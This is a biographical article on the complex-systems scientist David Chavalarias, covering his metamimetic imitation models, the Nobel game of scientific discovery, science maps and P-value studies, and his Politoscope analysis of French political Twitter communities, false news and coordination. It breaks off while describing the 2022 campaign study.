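# David Chavalarias: the career and research of a French complex-systems scientist

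## From mathematics to a theory of imitation, up to 2007

David Chavalarias is a French mathematician and cognitive scientist who studies how ideas, opinions and behaviour spread through large populations. He is a research director at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. He works at the Centre d'analyse et de mathématique sociales (CAMS), a laboratory of the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences (EHESS) in Paris that applies mathematics to social questions. He also directs the Paris Île-de-France Complex Systems Institute (ISC-PIF). He is best known to the public for the Politoscope, an observatory of French political exchanges on Twitter, and for his warnings about manipulation on social media.

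A complex system has overall behaviour that arises from many interacting parts and is hard to infer from any one of them. A traffic jam is a familiar example, since no driver intends it. Researchers often study such systems with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals, called agents, follow simple rules while the researcher observes the collective result. Chavalarias's first theory was an agent-based model of imitation.

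He studied mathematics and computer science at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan and then turned to cognitive science at the École Polytechnique, according to VideoLectures' *David Chavalarias*, a short biography on a site for recorded academic talks. He did his research with CNRS funding at the CREA, the École Polytechnique's centre for applied epistemology. He completed his doctorate there in 2004 with the thesis *Métadynamiques en Cognition Sociale*, and in 2016 he added a habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctorates, at the EHESS. In the thesis's subtitle, he asks which definition of "best" is the best. The question is serious because a modeller who searches for the best strategy in a society has already decided what counts as best, usually for everyone in the model.

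### Where preferences come from

Standard economic models assume that people's preferences are fixed and that neither experience nor other people's choices alter them. Chavalarias quotes the economist Alan Kirman on this convention in *La modélisation des dynamiques sociales appelle-t-elle de nouveaux formalismes mathématiques ?* (2017), a lecture on whether social dynamics call for new mathematics. He also cites Elinor Ostrom, who proposed that modellers assume several types of person instead of a single profit-maximising one. Chavalarias also wants the model to produce the proportions of these types as a result.

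Modellers who add imitation face the same difficulty one level up, because they must choose a rule for whom people copy. Some assume that people copy whoever earns the most, others that they copy the majority. One answer is that natural selection determined the rule and made humans somewhat conformist. In *Metamimetic Games Modeling Metadynamics in Social Cognition*, which a journal of social simulation published the following year, Chavalarias (2005) objects that genes change too slowly to explain societies that transform within a lifetime. This is evidence against an inherited rule, but much weaker evidence against an inherited ability to switch rules as circumstances change. His own theory needs such an ability, since he builds it on two capacities he considers distinctively human: thinking about one's own thinking and seeing oneself as others do.

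The older source for his answer is Gabriel Tarde, a French sociologist of the late nineteenth century, who thought that people acquire their goals by imitation along with their habits. René Girard, a literary critic and anthropologist, later argued that people want things because others want them. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and, in his early work, the economist André Orléan took up Girard's view in economics. Most economists who study imitation hold the reverse, that a person with settled goals copies someone who is good at reaching them. Chavalarias (2007), in *La part mimétique des dynamiques de cognition sociale*, finds each account incomplete. In Girard's version, everyone chooses whom to imitate in the same way, whatever they desire. In the economists' version, a greedy person copies the rich and stays greedy for life. Tarde had combined the two ideas almost in passing, when he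 wrote that people adopt an innovation because it agrees with goals they already have, and added in brackets that they had acquired those goals by imitation too.

In the same article, Chavalarias uses a beehive to distinguish collective cognition from social cognition. When the hive warms up, some bees beat their wings to ventilate it. The temperature at which a bee starts is set by its genes and varies from bee to bee, so more bees join in as the heat rises, and the hive stays cool without occupying more workers than it needs. This is collective cognition, in which a whole population processes information that no single member handles. Human societies differ from the hive because culture shapes what people are sensitive to, and because people respond to one another's beliefs, intentions and values, which change as a result. Chavalarias reserves "social cognition" for the process in which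 the distribution of goals, beliefs and representations in a society shifts through their use. He acknowledges in a footnote that ethologists have found the rudiments of this process in some primates and cetaceans.

### Metamimetic games

The metamimetic game is his formal version of the idea. Every agent has a behaviour and a rule of imitation. The rule assigns a number to each neighbour's situation and to the agent's own, then selects a trait to copy from whoever has the highest number. Two agents with different rules can rank the same neighbours in opposite orders.

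Chavalarias derives his rules from what agents can perceive and compute. They can see how much each neighbour earns and how common each trait is, find the larger of two numbers, and reverse an ordering. These abilities produce four types of agent: maximisers copy the highest earner, minimisers copy the lowest earner, conformists follow the majority, and anti-conformists follow the minority. Chavalarias includes even the odd case of the minimiser because, following a remark of Tarde's, he argues that anyone who can conceive of a rule can conceive of its opposite. The modeller should therefore keep both and see whether the dynamics eliminate one.

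The game is "meta" because the rule is itself a trait that agents can copy. Each agent uses its current rule to judge which rule is best, as Chavalarias explains in the lecture. If a maximiser finds that its richest neighbour is a conformist, conformism is the better rule by the maximiser's own standard. An agent able to hold two goals at once would adopt conformism as a means and keep profit as the end. Chavalarias gives each agent a "cognitive bound", the number of rules it can stack. When the bound is one, the new rule replaces the old, and the means becomes the end. His everyday example is a researcher who starts raising money to do research and ends up with time only for administration.

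The smallest such game has two agents, two behaviours (cooperate or defect) and two rules (maximise or conform), which makes sixteen possible states. A defector always earns more than a cooperator it meets. Suppose the first agent is a cooperating maximiser and the second a defecting conformist. The first sees that the second is richer, so it becomes a conformist and begins to defect. At the same time, the second conforms to the first by becoming a maximiser, but it keeps defecting because defection paid best. The two now earn the same but follow different rules. The first, now a conformist, copies the second, and both end up as defecting maximisers. Chavalarias shows that six of the sixteen states can persist, but that if agents occasionally make small random mistakes, the pair spends nearly all its time as two defecting maximisers.

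A resting point of this kind is called a "counterfactually stable state". If ν_A(B) is the value that agent A, using its own rule, gives to being in B's place, the state is stable when ν_A(B) is no greater than ν_A(A) for every agent A and every neighbour B whose strategy differs from A's. This means that no agent calculates that it would be better off in such a neighbour's place. Because each agent uses its own rule, a population can be stable even when its members want incompatible things.

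### Farmers on a grid

For the 2017 lecture Chavalarias dressed the game up as a choice of farming method. Farmers occupy the squares of a grid, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A farmer works either organically, which benefits the neighbours, or intensively, which harms them. The number p, between 0 and 0.5, measures how strong the temptation is to farm intensively. With p = 0.3, one farmer earns the following from one neighbour:

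| | Neighbour is organic | Neighbour is intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Organic farmer earns | 1 − p = 0.7 | 0 |
| Intensive farmer earns | 1 | p = 0.3 |

A farmer's income is the sum of the payoffs from all eight neighbours. *Endogenous distributions in multi-agents models* (Chavalarias, 2007), a workshop paper that uses the same payoffs, states this explicitly. An organic farmer with five organic and three intensive neighbours earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. A neighbouring intensive farmer with four neighbours of each kind earns 4 × 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 5.2.

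A farmer who switches from organic to intensive gains 0.3 from each neighbour, whatever that neighbour does, for a total of 2.4. But the neighbours lose 0.7 each, for a total of 5.6. This creates a dilemma, because each farmer earns 5.6 if everyone is organic but only 2.4 if everyone is intensive.

Suppose that 5.2 is the highest income our organic farmer can see. What it does next depends on the farmers' types and on the order of events, because agents revise their rule before they use it to choose a behaviour. If the farmer and its rich neighbour are both maximisers, the farmer keeps its rule and switches to intensive farming. If the farmer is a maximiser but the rich neighbour is a conformist, and no better-off neighbour is a maximiser, the farmer becomes a conformist. It then sees that most of its neighbours are organic and stays organic, even though the neighbour whose rule it copied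 farms intensively. A farmer who was a conformist from the start also stays organic, as long as most of its neighbours are conformists too. If most of them are maximisers, it becomes a maximiser and switches to intensive farming for the income of 5.2.

Chavalarias adds a measure of satisfaction, which scores an agent's situation from 0, the worst it can see around it, to 1, the best, as judged by its own rule. If the poorest farmer in view earns 2.1 and the richest 5.2, the maximiser on 3.5 scores (3.5 − 2.1) / (5.2 − 2.1), or about 0.45. An agent that scores under 1 looks for a change. Because the scale has no unit, a modeller can average the scores of maximisers and conformists without treating money and company as the same good. In a counterfactually stable state, the average is exactly 1.

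By this measure, satisfaction is perfect in a village where all the farmers are intensive maximisers, because each earns 2.4 and nobody sees anyone doing better, even though all of them would earn more than twice as much if the village went organic. These agents can want only what some neighbour already has. People also look ahead, and in the 2005 text Chavalarias lists foresight among the things that later models should include.

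### What the simulations produced

The grid came from Martin Nowak and Robert May, who in 1992 placed cooperators and defectors on a lattice and let every agent copy its most successful neighbour. Cooperation survived in their model only when the temptation to defect lay within a narrow range. In *Meta-mimetism in Spatial Games* (2003), Chavalarias and Paul Bourgine, a CREA colleague who remained a collaborator, kept the lattice but let agents copy one another's rules of imitation. Each agent also played against itself, and the model included random copiers, which copied traits at random in proportion to their frequency, in place of minimisers. Across 180 runs, the population settled within about twenty rounds. By then the random copiers had died out, and about 70% of agents were conformists and 20% maximisers. Cooperators survived in every setting tested, making up between 5% and 83% of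 the final population.

The 2007 workshop paper uses the four types described above. Chavalarias ran fifty simulations of 10,000 agents, with equal shares of each type at the start, 30% of agents cooperating, and a standard set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose to 44%, whereas in Nowak and May's original model it would have fallen to zero under the same payoffs. The population settled at about 48% conformists, 27% maximisers, 20% minimisers and 5% anti-conformists. Most agents had changed both rule and behaviour by then, some several times. On the map of the grid, conformists fill large areas that are uniformly cooperative or uniformly defecting, and anti-conformists are scattered singly among them. Maximisers and minimisers are interlaced, and the maximisers gain at the expense of the minimisers, who aim for low payoffs.

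The minimisers all cooperate, since cooperating is the surest way to earn little. They make up 20% of the population, and so nearly half of the 44% who cooperate. The main result therefore depends partly on a type that few economists would include in a model, although cooperators also survived in the 2003 version, which had no minimisers. Minimisers probably also help to explain the paper's oddest finding, that when few agents cooperate at the start, a stronger temptation to defect leads to more cooperation in the end. The shares of maximisers and minimisers both grow with p, and the added minimisers all cooperate.

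Chavalarias concludes from these runs that cooperation is a by-product of people becoming different from one another, a thesis reflected in the title of his 2008 book chapter, *Cooperation as the Outcome of a Social Differentiation Process in Metamimetic Games*. By the count in his lecture, more than 10,000 articles try to explain how selfish rational agents manage to cooperate. He thinks this question makes no more sense than asking how altruistic agents do, because both questions assume the agents' motives from the start.

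The patterns in Nowak and May's model were known to break down when agents did not all revise their strategies at the same instant. Chavalarias tested whether his own model had this weakness, in a way typical of him. He gave each agent one probability of reconsidering its rule and another of reconsidering its behaviour, both starting at one half. Whenever an agent copied another's rule, it also copied these probabilities, with small errors. Similar patterns formed, though he reports the test for only one set of payoffs.

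Mistakes, on the other hand, matter a great deal. In the lecture, Chavalarias considers a population of maximisers and conformists, with p = 0.3, who have all ended up farming intensively. A conformist near the edge of a conformist district tries organic methods by accident, and each of its neighbours earns 3.1 that season instead of 2.4. A maximiser just too far away to benefit still earns 2.4, sees a conformist earning 3.1, and becomes a conformist too. The district grows at a speed roughly proportional to its perimeter times the error rate, until the whole population is conformist. Errors in copying rules have the opposite effect. With an error rate of 2%, about 99% of the population ends up as maximisers. The mix of types therefore depends on the kind of mistake people tend to make, which cannot be predicted from the payoffs alone.

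### What the model leaves open

Chavalarias describes his work as a model of concepts rather than a model of reality, a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, so none of these percentages describes a real population. He compares the model to a circle scribbled on paper, which helps people think about circles even though it has almost none of their properties. The share of conformists fell from 70% in the 2003 version to 48% in the 2007 version, after changes to the available rules and the payoffs.

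The results depend heavily on several assumptions. The agents in these simulations read their neighbours' rules without error, whereas people have to guess at motives. They hold one goal at a time, which Chavalarias calls unrealistic. They also live on a grid. In a later project on the same games, *Endogenization of topology formation in metamimetic games*, Ratamero points out that real social networks look more like "small worlds", where a few long-distance ties put almost everyone within easy reach of everyone else. Chavalarias suspected that the shape of the network determines the share of anti-conformists, which hardly moved whatever else he changed.

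Novelty is harder to model because agents can choose only among rules that the programmer's language can express. A population of conformists and anti-conformists, for example, will never invent money and begin to care about it. In the 2005 text, Chavalarias doubts that any simulation could overcome this limit, and he leaves open how much modellers miss because of it.

He nonetheless draws practical lessons. On global warming, he argues in the workshop paper that how mentalities change matters more than how people respond to economic incentives. The lecture ends with the example of Antanas Mockus, a mayor of Bogotá who drew on participatory theatre to change how citizens behaved, and cites a fall in the city's homicide rate from 82 to 35 per 100,000 between 1993 and 2000. But according to the lecture, Mockus was the new mayor in 1996, three years after the start of that period, and the comparison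 does not separate the effect of the theatre from other causes.

The model yields predictions that an experiment could test, chiefly about how the shares of the types and the rate of cooperation change as the dilemma gets stronger. Chavalarias invited such tests in 2007 and expected them to refute the model because it was so simple.

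## Mapping science and directing the Complex Systems Institute, 2005 to 2016

Chavalarias had already tried another model on human players by the time he invited tests of his metamimetic games. The model, which he and his colleagues called the Nobel game, treats research as a contest in publishing and refuting theories. It began as his 1998 master's thesis at the École Polytechnique, which Paul Bourgine supervised.

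The premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. If he is right, researchers never reach a point where they know a theory is true and can stop testing. They have to weigh the risk of being refuted if they publish early against the risk that a rival will publish first if they keep testing.

### The Nobel game

Chavalarias, Charron and colleagues (2005) based the laboratory version in *Nobel, le jeu de la decouverte scientifique* on Eleusis, a card game in which players try to discover a hidden rule about which card may follow which. Each player proposes pairs of cards in private, and a computer shows whether each pair obeys the rule. A player who thinks they have found the rule can publish it and score points. Anyone who then finds a pair that contradicts the published rule can refute it and gain points, and the player who published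 it loses the same number.

Suppose the hidden rule is that number cards and face cards alternate, but a player suspects that colours alternate. The queen of spades followed by the ten of hearts fits both ideas. So does the ace of hearts followed by the king of clubs, since an ace counts as a number. If the player publishes the colour rule, a rival who knows that the king of hearts may also follow the ace of hearts can refute it.

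Ten volunteers, mostly students, faced 34 hidden rules. A refutation was worth twice as much as a publication, and the highest scorer was to win a cash "Nobel prize". The researchers planned two hours of play but recorded only 66 minutes. They sorted the players into four groups by how long each one tested before publishing and how long each spent trying to refute others. Two players worked only on publications. The error in the published rules fell steeply for 35 minutes and then settled below 10% of its maximum. The players may have learned from experience or copied one another's strategies, but one short session with ten people is not enough to tell which.

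The variety of strategies was hard to explain with the 1998 model, in which agents are identical and perfectly rational and so all behave alike. Chavalarias and his colleagues therefore modeled agents that imitate their more successful peers, as in his thesis.

He developed this version furthest in *What's wrong with science?* (Chavalarias, 2016), published in the journal *Scientometrics*. The article represents a true theory as one that passes every test and a flawed theory as one that passes each test with probability q. An agent's strategy consists of three numbers: how many tests it runs before publishing, how many it runs when trying to refute someone else, and how often it chooses new work over refutation. Agents with low scores are the most likely to copy a successful neighbour's strategy, with small errors.

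In his main examples, nine theories in ten are flawed, and a flawed theory passes each test with probability q = 0.98. It therefore has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of surviving fifty tests. Because flawed theories are so common, an agent who publishes after fifty successful tests at the start of the game will be wrong about 77% of the time. Waiting for 200 successful tests reduces this to about 14%, but gives a rival much longer to publish first.

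Chavalarias compared two runs with 1,000 agents and 30,000 theories, which differed only in the reward for publishing. When the reward for a publication was a tenth of that for a refutation, the agents needed 4,734 rounds to find half the true theories. When it was ten times as large as that for a refutation, they needed 1,499 rounds, but quality fell from 4.2 to 2.63 on a logarithmic scale, so a test of an accepted theory was about 37 times as likely to fail. On these figures, roughly 12% of accepted theories were flawed in the fast run and 0.3% in the slow one.

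Further simulations, run 100 times at each level of reward, produced the same trade-off once agents had found about a tenth of the true theories. Before that point, "publish or perish" incentives made almost no difference to speed or quality. Outcomes varied widely even under identical incentives, because imitation amplifies small early accidents. Some agents published far more than others although all were equally skilled, so Chavalarias questions what publication counts measure. The model shows that chance and strategy can produce such gaps, but not how much of the real gap they explain.

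He then looked for the same dynamics in particle physics, where an odd experimental result can set off a rush of papers that physicists call "ambulance chasing". For nine such episodes, he compared the growth in the number of papers with his simulations and found average gaps of 3.3% to 10%. The test is weak because he stretched the time axis of each simulation so that its final total matched the real one, then picked the best fit from a large set of runs. It also covers only the number of papers, whereas his main result is about their quality, which nobody can observe directly. Chavalarias acknowledges the risk of overfitting and claims only that the data do not contradict the model.

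### Maps of scientific fields

Theories in the Nobel game are independent, so refuting one reveals nothing about the rest. Real research topics overlap, and Chavalarias used science maps to study how. These maps are pictures of research fields computed from the words in publications. His main partner in this work was the computational social scientist Jean-Philippe Cointet.

A map starts with a list of terms and a count of how many publications contain each pair of them. Common words have high raw counts, so the next step is to measure how closely two terms are related, adjusting for how often each appears. Suppose that 100 papers mention "zebrafish", 2,000 mention "embryo" and 80 mention both. Then 80% of the zebrafish papers mention embryos, but only 4% of the embryo papers mention zebrafish. Chavalarias and Cointet used an asymmetric measure, which keeps this difference, where a symmetric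 one would merge the two percentages into one number. The difference can show which term is more specific, and so allows topics to be placed within broader topics.

An algorithm then finds groups of closely connected terms and treats each group as a field. The researchers repeat this for successive periods and link each field to earlier fields that share enough of its terms. The linked fields form a phylomemy, a family tree of fields. Unlike in a family tree of species, many of its branches join, because fields can merge.

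In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution* (*PLoS ONE*, 2013), Chavalarias and Cointet used this method to study the rise and decline of fields. They found that a field's density, or how tightly its terms are connected, correlates with its age and its chances of surviving into the next period. A typical field becomes denser after it emerges, renews its concepts by splitting or merging with others, and declines when its density drops too low. They measured density without using the family tree, so the correlation is not built into the method. But the correlation does not show that density helps a field survive, and a field can look as if it has disappeared when its members adopt new vocabulary.

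A phylomemy also depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics. Chavalarias returned to this problem with Quentin Lobbé and Alexandre Delanoë in *Draw me Science*, a 2022 article in *Scientometrics*. They reconstructed phylomemies at several levels of detail, letting readers move between a few broad branches and many narrow ones.

### Biases and P values

Chavalarias used the same methods in research on the reliability of medicine. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had argued in 2005 that most published research findings are false, a claim Chavalarias cites at the start of his *Scientometrics* article on the Nobel game. In 2010 he and Ioannidis published a map of the vocabulary of bias, based on some 17 million records in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Of the 235 names they had collected for types of bias, only 40 appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than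 100 articles each. The map showed which biases researchers tend to discuss together and in which fields, but not where the biases actually occur, since researchers who never mention a bias may have overlooked it.

Their larger study, with Joshua Wallach and Alvin Li, examined P values and appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result "significant" when its P value is below 0.05. The four authors used text mining to search 12.8 million abstracts and about 844,000 articles from 1990 to 2015. The share of abstracts that reported a P value rose from 7.3% in 1990 to 15.6% in 2014. Among abstracts and full articles with P values, 96% reported at least one of 0.05 or lower.

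A figure as high as 96% suggests that researchers and journals favour significant results, but it does not measure how strongly. The full articles with P values contained about nine on average, so many would include a significant one even without selective reporting. The authors also read 1,000 abstracts by hand. Of the 796 that reported empirical data, only 14 gave both the size of an effect and a confidence interval, a range showing the uncertainty of an estimate. Readers of the other abstracts could often learn that a result was significant but not whether it was large enough to matter.

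### Directing the institute

Chavalarias was still at the CREA in October 2005 and belonged to the CAMS by January 2015. The exact dates of his first permanent CNRS post, his move between the two laboratories and his promotion to research director remain unclear. RNSR's *ISC-PIF Institut des Systèmes Complexes de Paris Île-de-France*, an entry in France's national register of research units, dates his directorship of the Complex Systems Institute from 1 January 2014. He succeeded the geographer Arnaud Banos.

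The register also gives 2014 as the year the CNRS unit began, but the institute is older. The geographer Denise Pumain sat on its steering committee from 2006 to 2011, according to her CV from Panthéon-Sorbonne (2016). The CNRS, the unit's parent body, now classes it as a support and research unit, a category for units that provide services to other scientists. The institute offers training, workspace and shared computing, according to Labocine's *Institut des systèmes complexes*. It employs its own researchers and engineers and also hosts projects from partner laboratories. One hosted project, listed in ISC-PIF's *Residents*, is a database on the history of French financial markets. The institute occupies one of two stacked cubes in a City of Paris building by the architect Christian de Portzamparc, and artists use the other. The city also funded some of Chavalarias's work there, including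 part of the Nobel game.

In *Visions de la complexité. Le démon de Laplace dans tous ses états* (Deffuant, Banos and colleagues, 2015), Chavalarias and nine co-authors try to say what researchers who study subjects as different as financial markets, the climate and embryos have in common. They start from the demon of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, an imaginary intelligence that knows the position of every particle and every force in the universe and can therefore calculate the future. Some complexity researchers study systems whose future the demon could not calculate even though their rules are simple, such as three bodies attracting one another by gravity. Others use large datasets and powerful computers to build a more modest version of the demon for a limited system such as the climate. A third group asks whether the demon could simulate people, who imagine what others think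 and act on it.

The maps of science belong mostly to the second group and the metamimetic games to the third. In an essay from the same period, Chavalarias asked what happens when someone builds the second kind of demon for a society made up of the third kind of system.

### Von Foerster and Snowden

In 2016, the year of his habilitation, Chavalarias published the essay *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden* in *Big Data & Society*. It brings together Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence, and Heinz von Foerster, a founder of second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their own observers.

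At a seminar in Mexico in 1976, von Foerster proposed a conjecture about people who influence one another. He called their relations "trivial", or rigid, when knowing how some people behave makes it easy to infer how the others will behave. He suggested that the more rigid the relations are, the more the collective will seem to its members to have a life of its own that they cannot control, and the easier it will be for an outside observer to predict. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had already influenced Chavalarias's thinking on imitation, reported the conjecture and in 1987 helped prove a version of it in information theory.

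*Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden* (Chavalarias, 2015), a slightly different French version, illustrates the idea with two identical social networks that start with one user each. At each step, a user picked at random from both networks invites a newcomer, who always accepts. If the first invitation comes from network A, A has two users to B's one and a two-thirds chance of gaining the next. In Chavalarias's simulation, A's share fluctuated at first and then settled at about 80%. Once A has 800 of the 1,000 users, one more person changes its share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

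Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn and have proved that every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Network A won through an accident that became permanent, though its users might easily conclude that it won because it was better.

Chavalarias argues that recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what to show each user, make relations more rigid in von Foerster's sense. They infer each person's tastes from that person's and other people's past behaviour, then suggest what to do next. The suggestions change people by shaping their choices, and the system bases its next predictions on those choices. He reports that 60% of purchases on Netflix followed a recommendation. Some algorithms steer everyone towards the same hits, while others broaden what people see. He worries that companies choose between them for commercial reasons, although the choice may come to affect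 a country's culture as much as its education policy does.

His main evidence is an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who in 2006 let more than 14,000 people listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers ran several separate groups under the same conditions. The more people saw of one another's choices, the more they agreed within a group, but the harder it became to predict which songs would succeed in a given group. Paul Ormerod and Kristin Glass later analysed the same data as outside observers and found that, where social influence was strong, they could predict the final result from a small part of the download history.

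Chavalarias calls this the first experimental confirmation of the conjecture. The results support the part about prediction well and fit his older view that people acquire their preferences from one another. But von Foerster's claim was also about how a collective appears to its own members, and the results Chavalarias cites, which concern what people downloaded, do not establish that anyone felt powerless.

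Chavalarias brings up Snowden because an outside view of a platform is so valuable. Users see only their own part of the platform, while its owner, or an intelligence agency with access to its data, can follow the whole. If stronger mutual influence makes a society more predictable from outside, it may also make that society easier to manipulate. Chavalarias cites research on how search engines could sway voters, and he argues that democratic principles are far from respected in the digital public sphere. He wanted researchers to understand the laws that govern this sphere, which also requires an outside view.

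In a statement for the Berlin Biennale, where he showed a video in 2022, Chavalarias traces his research on groups to his astonishment at extreme events such as the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which many people attacked their fellow citizens. By late 2016 he was collecting political data himself. The slides for his 2017 lecture illustrate social differentiation, the central process in his metamimetic games, with a map of French political Twitter from August to December 2016. He made the map for the Politoscope with Noé Gaumont and Maziyar Panahi. According to ISC-PIF's *The Nobel Game*, they had also helped develop the online version of that game.

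## Measuring political communities on Twitter, 2016 to 2022

The map of French political Twitter in Chavalarias's 2017 slides was an early product of the Politoscope, which the Complex Systems Institute ran from 2016 to 2023. It let the public see a platform from the outside, an idea he had discussed in the essay on von Foerster and Snowden. In CNRS News' *How social networks manipulate public opinion*, Chavalarias explains that he wanted to put politicians' statements in a longer context and identify collective attempts to influence opinion.

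### From retweets to communities

The Politoscope collected tweets by and about some 3,700 French political figures, along with any tweet that contained certain political keywords. In *Unveiling Political Influence Through Social Media*, Achitouv and Chavalarias (2025) estimate that it captured between 30% and 80% of the tweets about the candidates and the chosen terms. Every day, a program built a network from the previous 15 days of retweets (republished messages from other users). It linked two accounts if there had been at least three retweets between them, and kept only accounts with links to at least three others.

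The program then divided this network with the Louvain algorithm, which groups accounts that have many links with one another and few with everyone else. The program labelled each group by the political leaders it contained. If Marine Le Pen's account was in a group, every tweet from that group counted as coming from the Le Pen community. Researchers can set the algorithm to find a few large groups or many small ones, so there is no single correct number of communities. Most accounts that tweet about politics belong to none of them, and Chavalarias and his colleagues call these accounts "the sea".

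The method draws partly on Gabriel Tarde, whose ideas about imitation also shaped the metamimetic games. In *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias (2018) quote his definition of a social group as people who imitate one another, or who resemble one another because they once copied the same model. A retweet is an exact copy with a date and a source, so researchers can observe imitation directly.

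They also read repeated retweets as agreement. People often follow an opponent's account to monitor it, and they rarely unfollow anyone, so the accounts someone follows are poor evidence of their current views. Few people repeatedly retweet a politician they dislike without adding a comment. The assumption is weaker for a single retweet, and it often fails when the retweet comes late. Someone who retweets a minister's promise two years later may well want to embarrass the minister.

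### The 2017 presidential election

For their study of the 2017 election, published in *PLoS ONE*, Gaumont and colleagues collected almost 60 million tweets from 2.4 million accounts over eleven months. They estimated that bots sent fewer than 5% of the tweets. They assigned nearly 190,000 accounts to a political community at some point in the campaign.

To check these assignments, they took about 2,400 of the accounts they followed and 2,500 random ones, all active in early February 2017. They read the profiles and noted every account that openly supported a party. When the program assigned one of these accounts to a party, the assignment matched the profile more than 93% of the time. But it found only about 63% of the declared supporters and left most of the rest without a community. People who announce their party are likely to be the easiest to classify, as the researchers acknowledge,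 so the method probably does worse on everyone else.

Among the politicians and other accounts that the Politoscope followed, the program placed 14 declared supporters of various parties in the camp of Emmanuel Macron's new party, though only one of them had declared for him. The researchers suggest that the others were already relaying his messages but were not ready to support him openly. That is plausible, since many politicians later defected to him. But it means that the researchers treat a mismatch between the program's placement and an account's profile as an early discovery in this case, although they count such mismatches as errors elsewhere.

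They then compared the communities from week to week. When Macron announced his candidacy in November 2016, his community barely grew, and a week later it had 472 accounts. President François Hollande then said he would not run again. Macron's community grew to 749 accounts that week and 1,479 the next, while the community around Hollande and his prime minister, Manuel Valls, stopped growing.

On the right, François Fillon's community grew steadily before his party's primary, although the polls favoured Alain Juppé. Fillon won, and supporters of the defeated former president Nicolas Sarkozy were slow to join him. By 23 January 2017, some had formed a separate community after a quarrel over parliamentary seats. Two days later, the newspaper *Le Canard enchaîné* published its first revelations about payments to Fillon's wife. In early March, many Sarkozy supporters moved towards Juppé, hoping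 he would replace Fillon as the candidate. When Juppé declined, some moved to Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, a smaller candidate on the right. Most of those left him when he allied with Le Pen.

Gaumont and colleagues present this match with events as a second validation, and argue that retweets sometimes revealed changes before the press did. The match is impressively detailed, but the researchers chose the headlines after they knew how the campaign had gone, and they do not report how many splits and mergers matched no event. Publishing the weekly shifts as predictions would have been a stricter test.

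Le Pen's community was the most loyal, with members posting about 96% of their community tweets inside her camp. Fillon's was the most active, averaging 276 political tweets per member between February and the first round. Macron's and Jean-Luc Mélenchon's communities were the largest, but their members stayed for less time and devoted a smaller share of their tweets to politics. The researchers take this as a sign that both candidates were recruiting people who had not been very political before.

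The table compares the size of five Twitter communities between 1 February and 22 April with the first-round results, although the Twitter data do not measure support among voters. The last two columns show how often each community shared links to false stories and to corrections of them across the whole collection.

| Community | Accounts | First-round vote | False stories shared | Corrections shared |
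|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macron (centre) | 24,803 | 24.0% | 65 | 499 |
| Mélenchon (radical left) | 22,118 | 19.6% | 143 | 98 |
| Hamon (Socialist) | 18,950 | 6.4% | 21 | 69 |
| Le Pen (far right) | 18,438 | 21.3% | 1,086 | 8 |
| Fillon (right) | 18,264 | 20.0% | 2,481 | 15 |

Benoît Hamon's community had slightly more accounts than Le Pen's or Fillon's, but he won less than a third as many votes as either. The table counts every account that spent even one day in a community, so part of the gap may come from supporters who left him late in the campaign for a candidate with a better chance. Twitter users were also not a representative sample of the French electorate.

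### False news and hostile campaigning

To measure the spread of false news, the researchers used a list of 179 stories that journalists at *Le Monde* had debunked, such as a claim that Saudi Arabia had paid for more than 30% of Macron's campaign. They found 4,888 shares of links to these stories. The article gives this as 0.08% of the 60 million tweets, but the correct figure is about 0.008%. Links to *Le Monde*'s corrections appeared 1,275 times, so the false stories were shared almost four times as often as the corrections.

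People shared the false stories more than the corrections, but the false stories spread across fewer communities. The researchers measured spread in a way that gives little weight to communities that shared only a few links. By this measure, false stories reached the equivalent of 3.8 communities, corrections 7.7, and political retweets in general about 13. Fillon's and Le Pen's communities accounted for 73% of the false-news shares. The sea produced 43% of all tweets but only 19% of the false-news shares, which suggests that committed activists did most of the spreading. The false stories and the corrections mostly reached different people.

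Gaumont and colleagues conclude from this that it may be better to aim corrections at the few communities where a rumour is already circulating. A correction broadcast to everyone may introduce the rumour to people who had never heard it, some of whom will believe it.

The difference between left and right depends on which stories journalists chose at *Le Monde*, a newspaper the article describes as centre-left. If they paid more attention to rumours on the right, the right would look worse than it was. This selection effect would have to be very large to explain a gap of 2,481 shares to 21, but it could easily change the ranking of communities that are closer together. The study also does not establish who shared the rumours. The researchers point out that it could have been party leaders, ordinary activists, bots or outsiders pretending to be supporters.

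The same three researchers studied the tone of the campaign in a 2019 article in the journal *Réseaux*. In a seminar summary from the CNRS, they distinguish three ways to win votes: promoting one's own ideas, attacking those of opponents, and making one's name familiar. They measured how candidates used each on Twitter and how activists divided these tasks with their leader. This division varied between communities, and a change in it could indicate that activists were losing confidence in the leader.

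They also found an anomaly in how every candidate treated Le Pen. Their earlier article in the newspaper *Libération*, which Gaumont and colleagues cite, suggests that this was because Le Pen was well placed to reach the second round and most of the other leaders preferred to fight one another for the chance to face her there.

Politicians could also use such methods. Gaumont and colleagues warn that anyone with fairly modest computing power could now sort a large part of a country's electorate by political opinion, using only public posts. They anonymised their data and named only well-known politicians. They hoped the public website would make users more aware of the digital traces they leave.

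### Coordination in the 2022 campaign

Chavalarias and Panahi studied the next presidential election with Victor Chomel, focusing on astroturfing, which is coordinated activity made to look like spontaneous public support. In *Manipulation During the French Presidential Campaign* (Chomel, Panahi and Chavalarias, 2023), they searched about 160 million tweets and retweets, from October 2021 to the second round in April 2022, for three traces of coordination.

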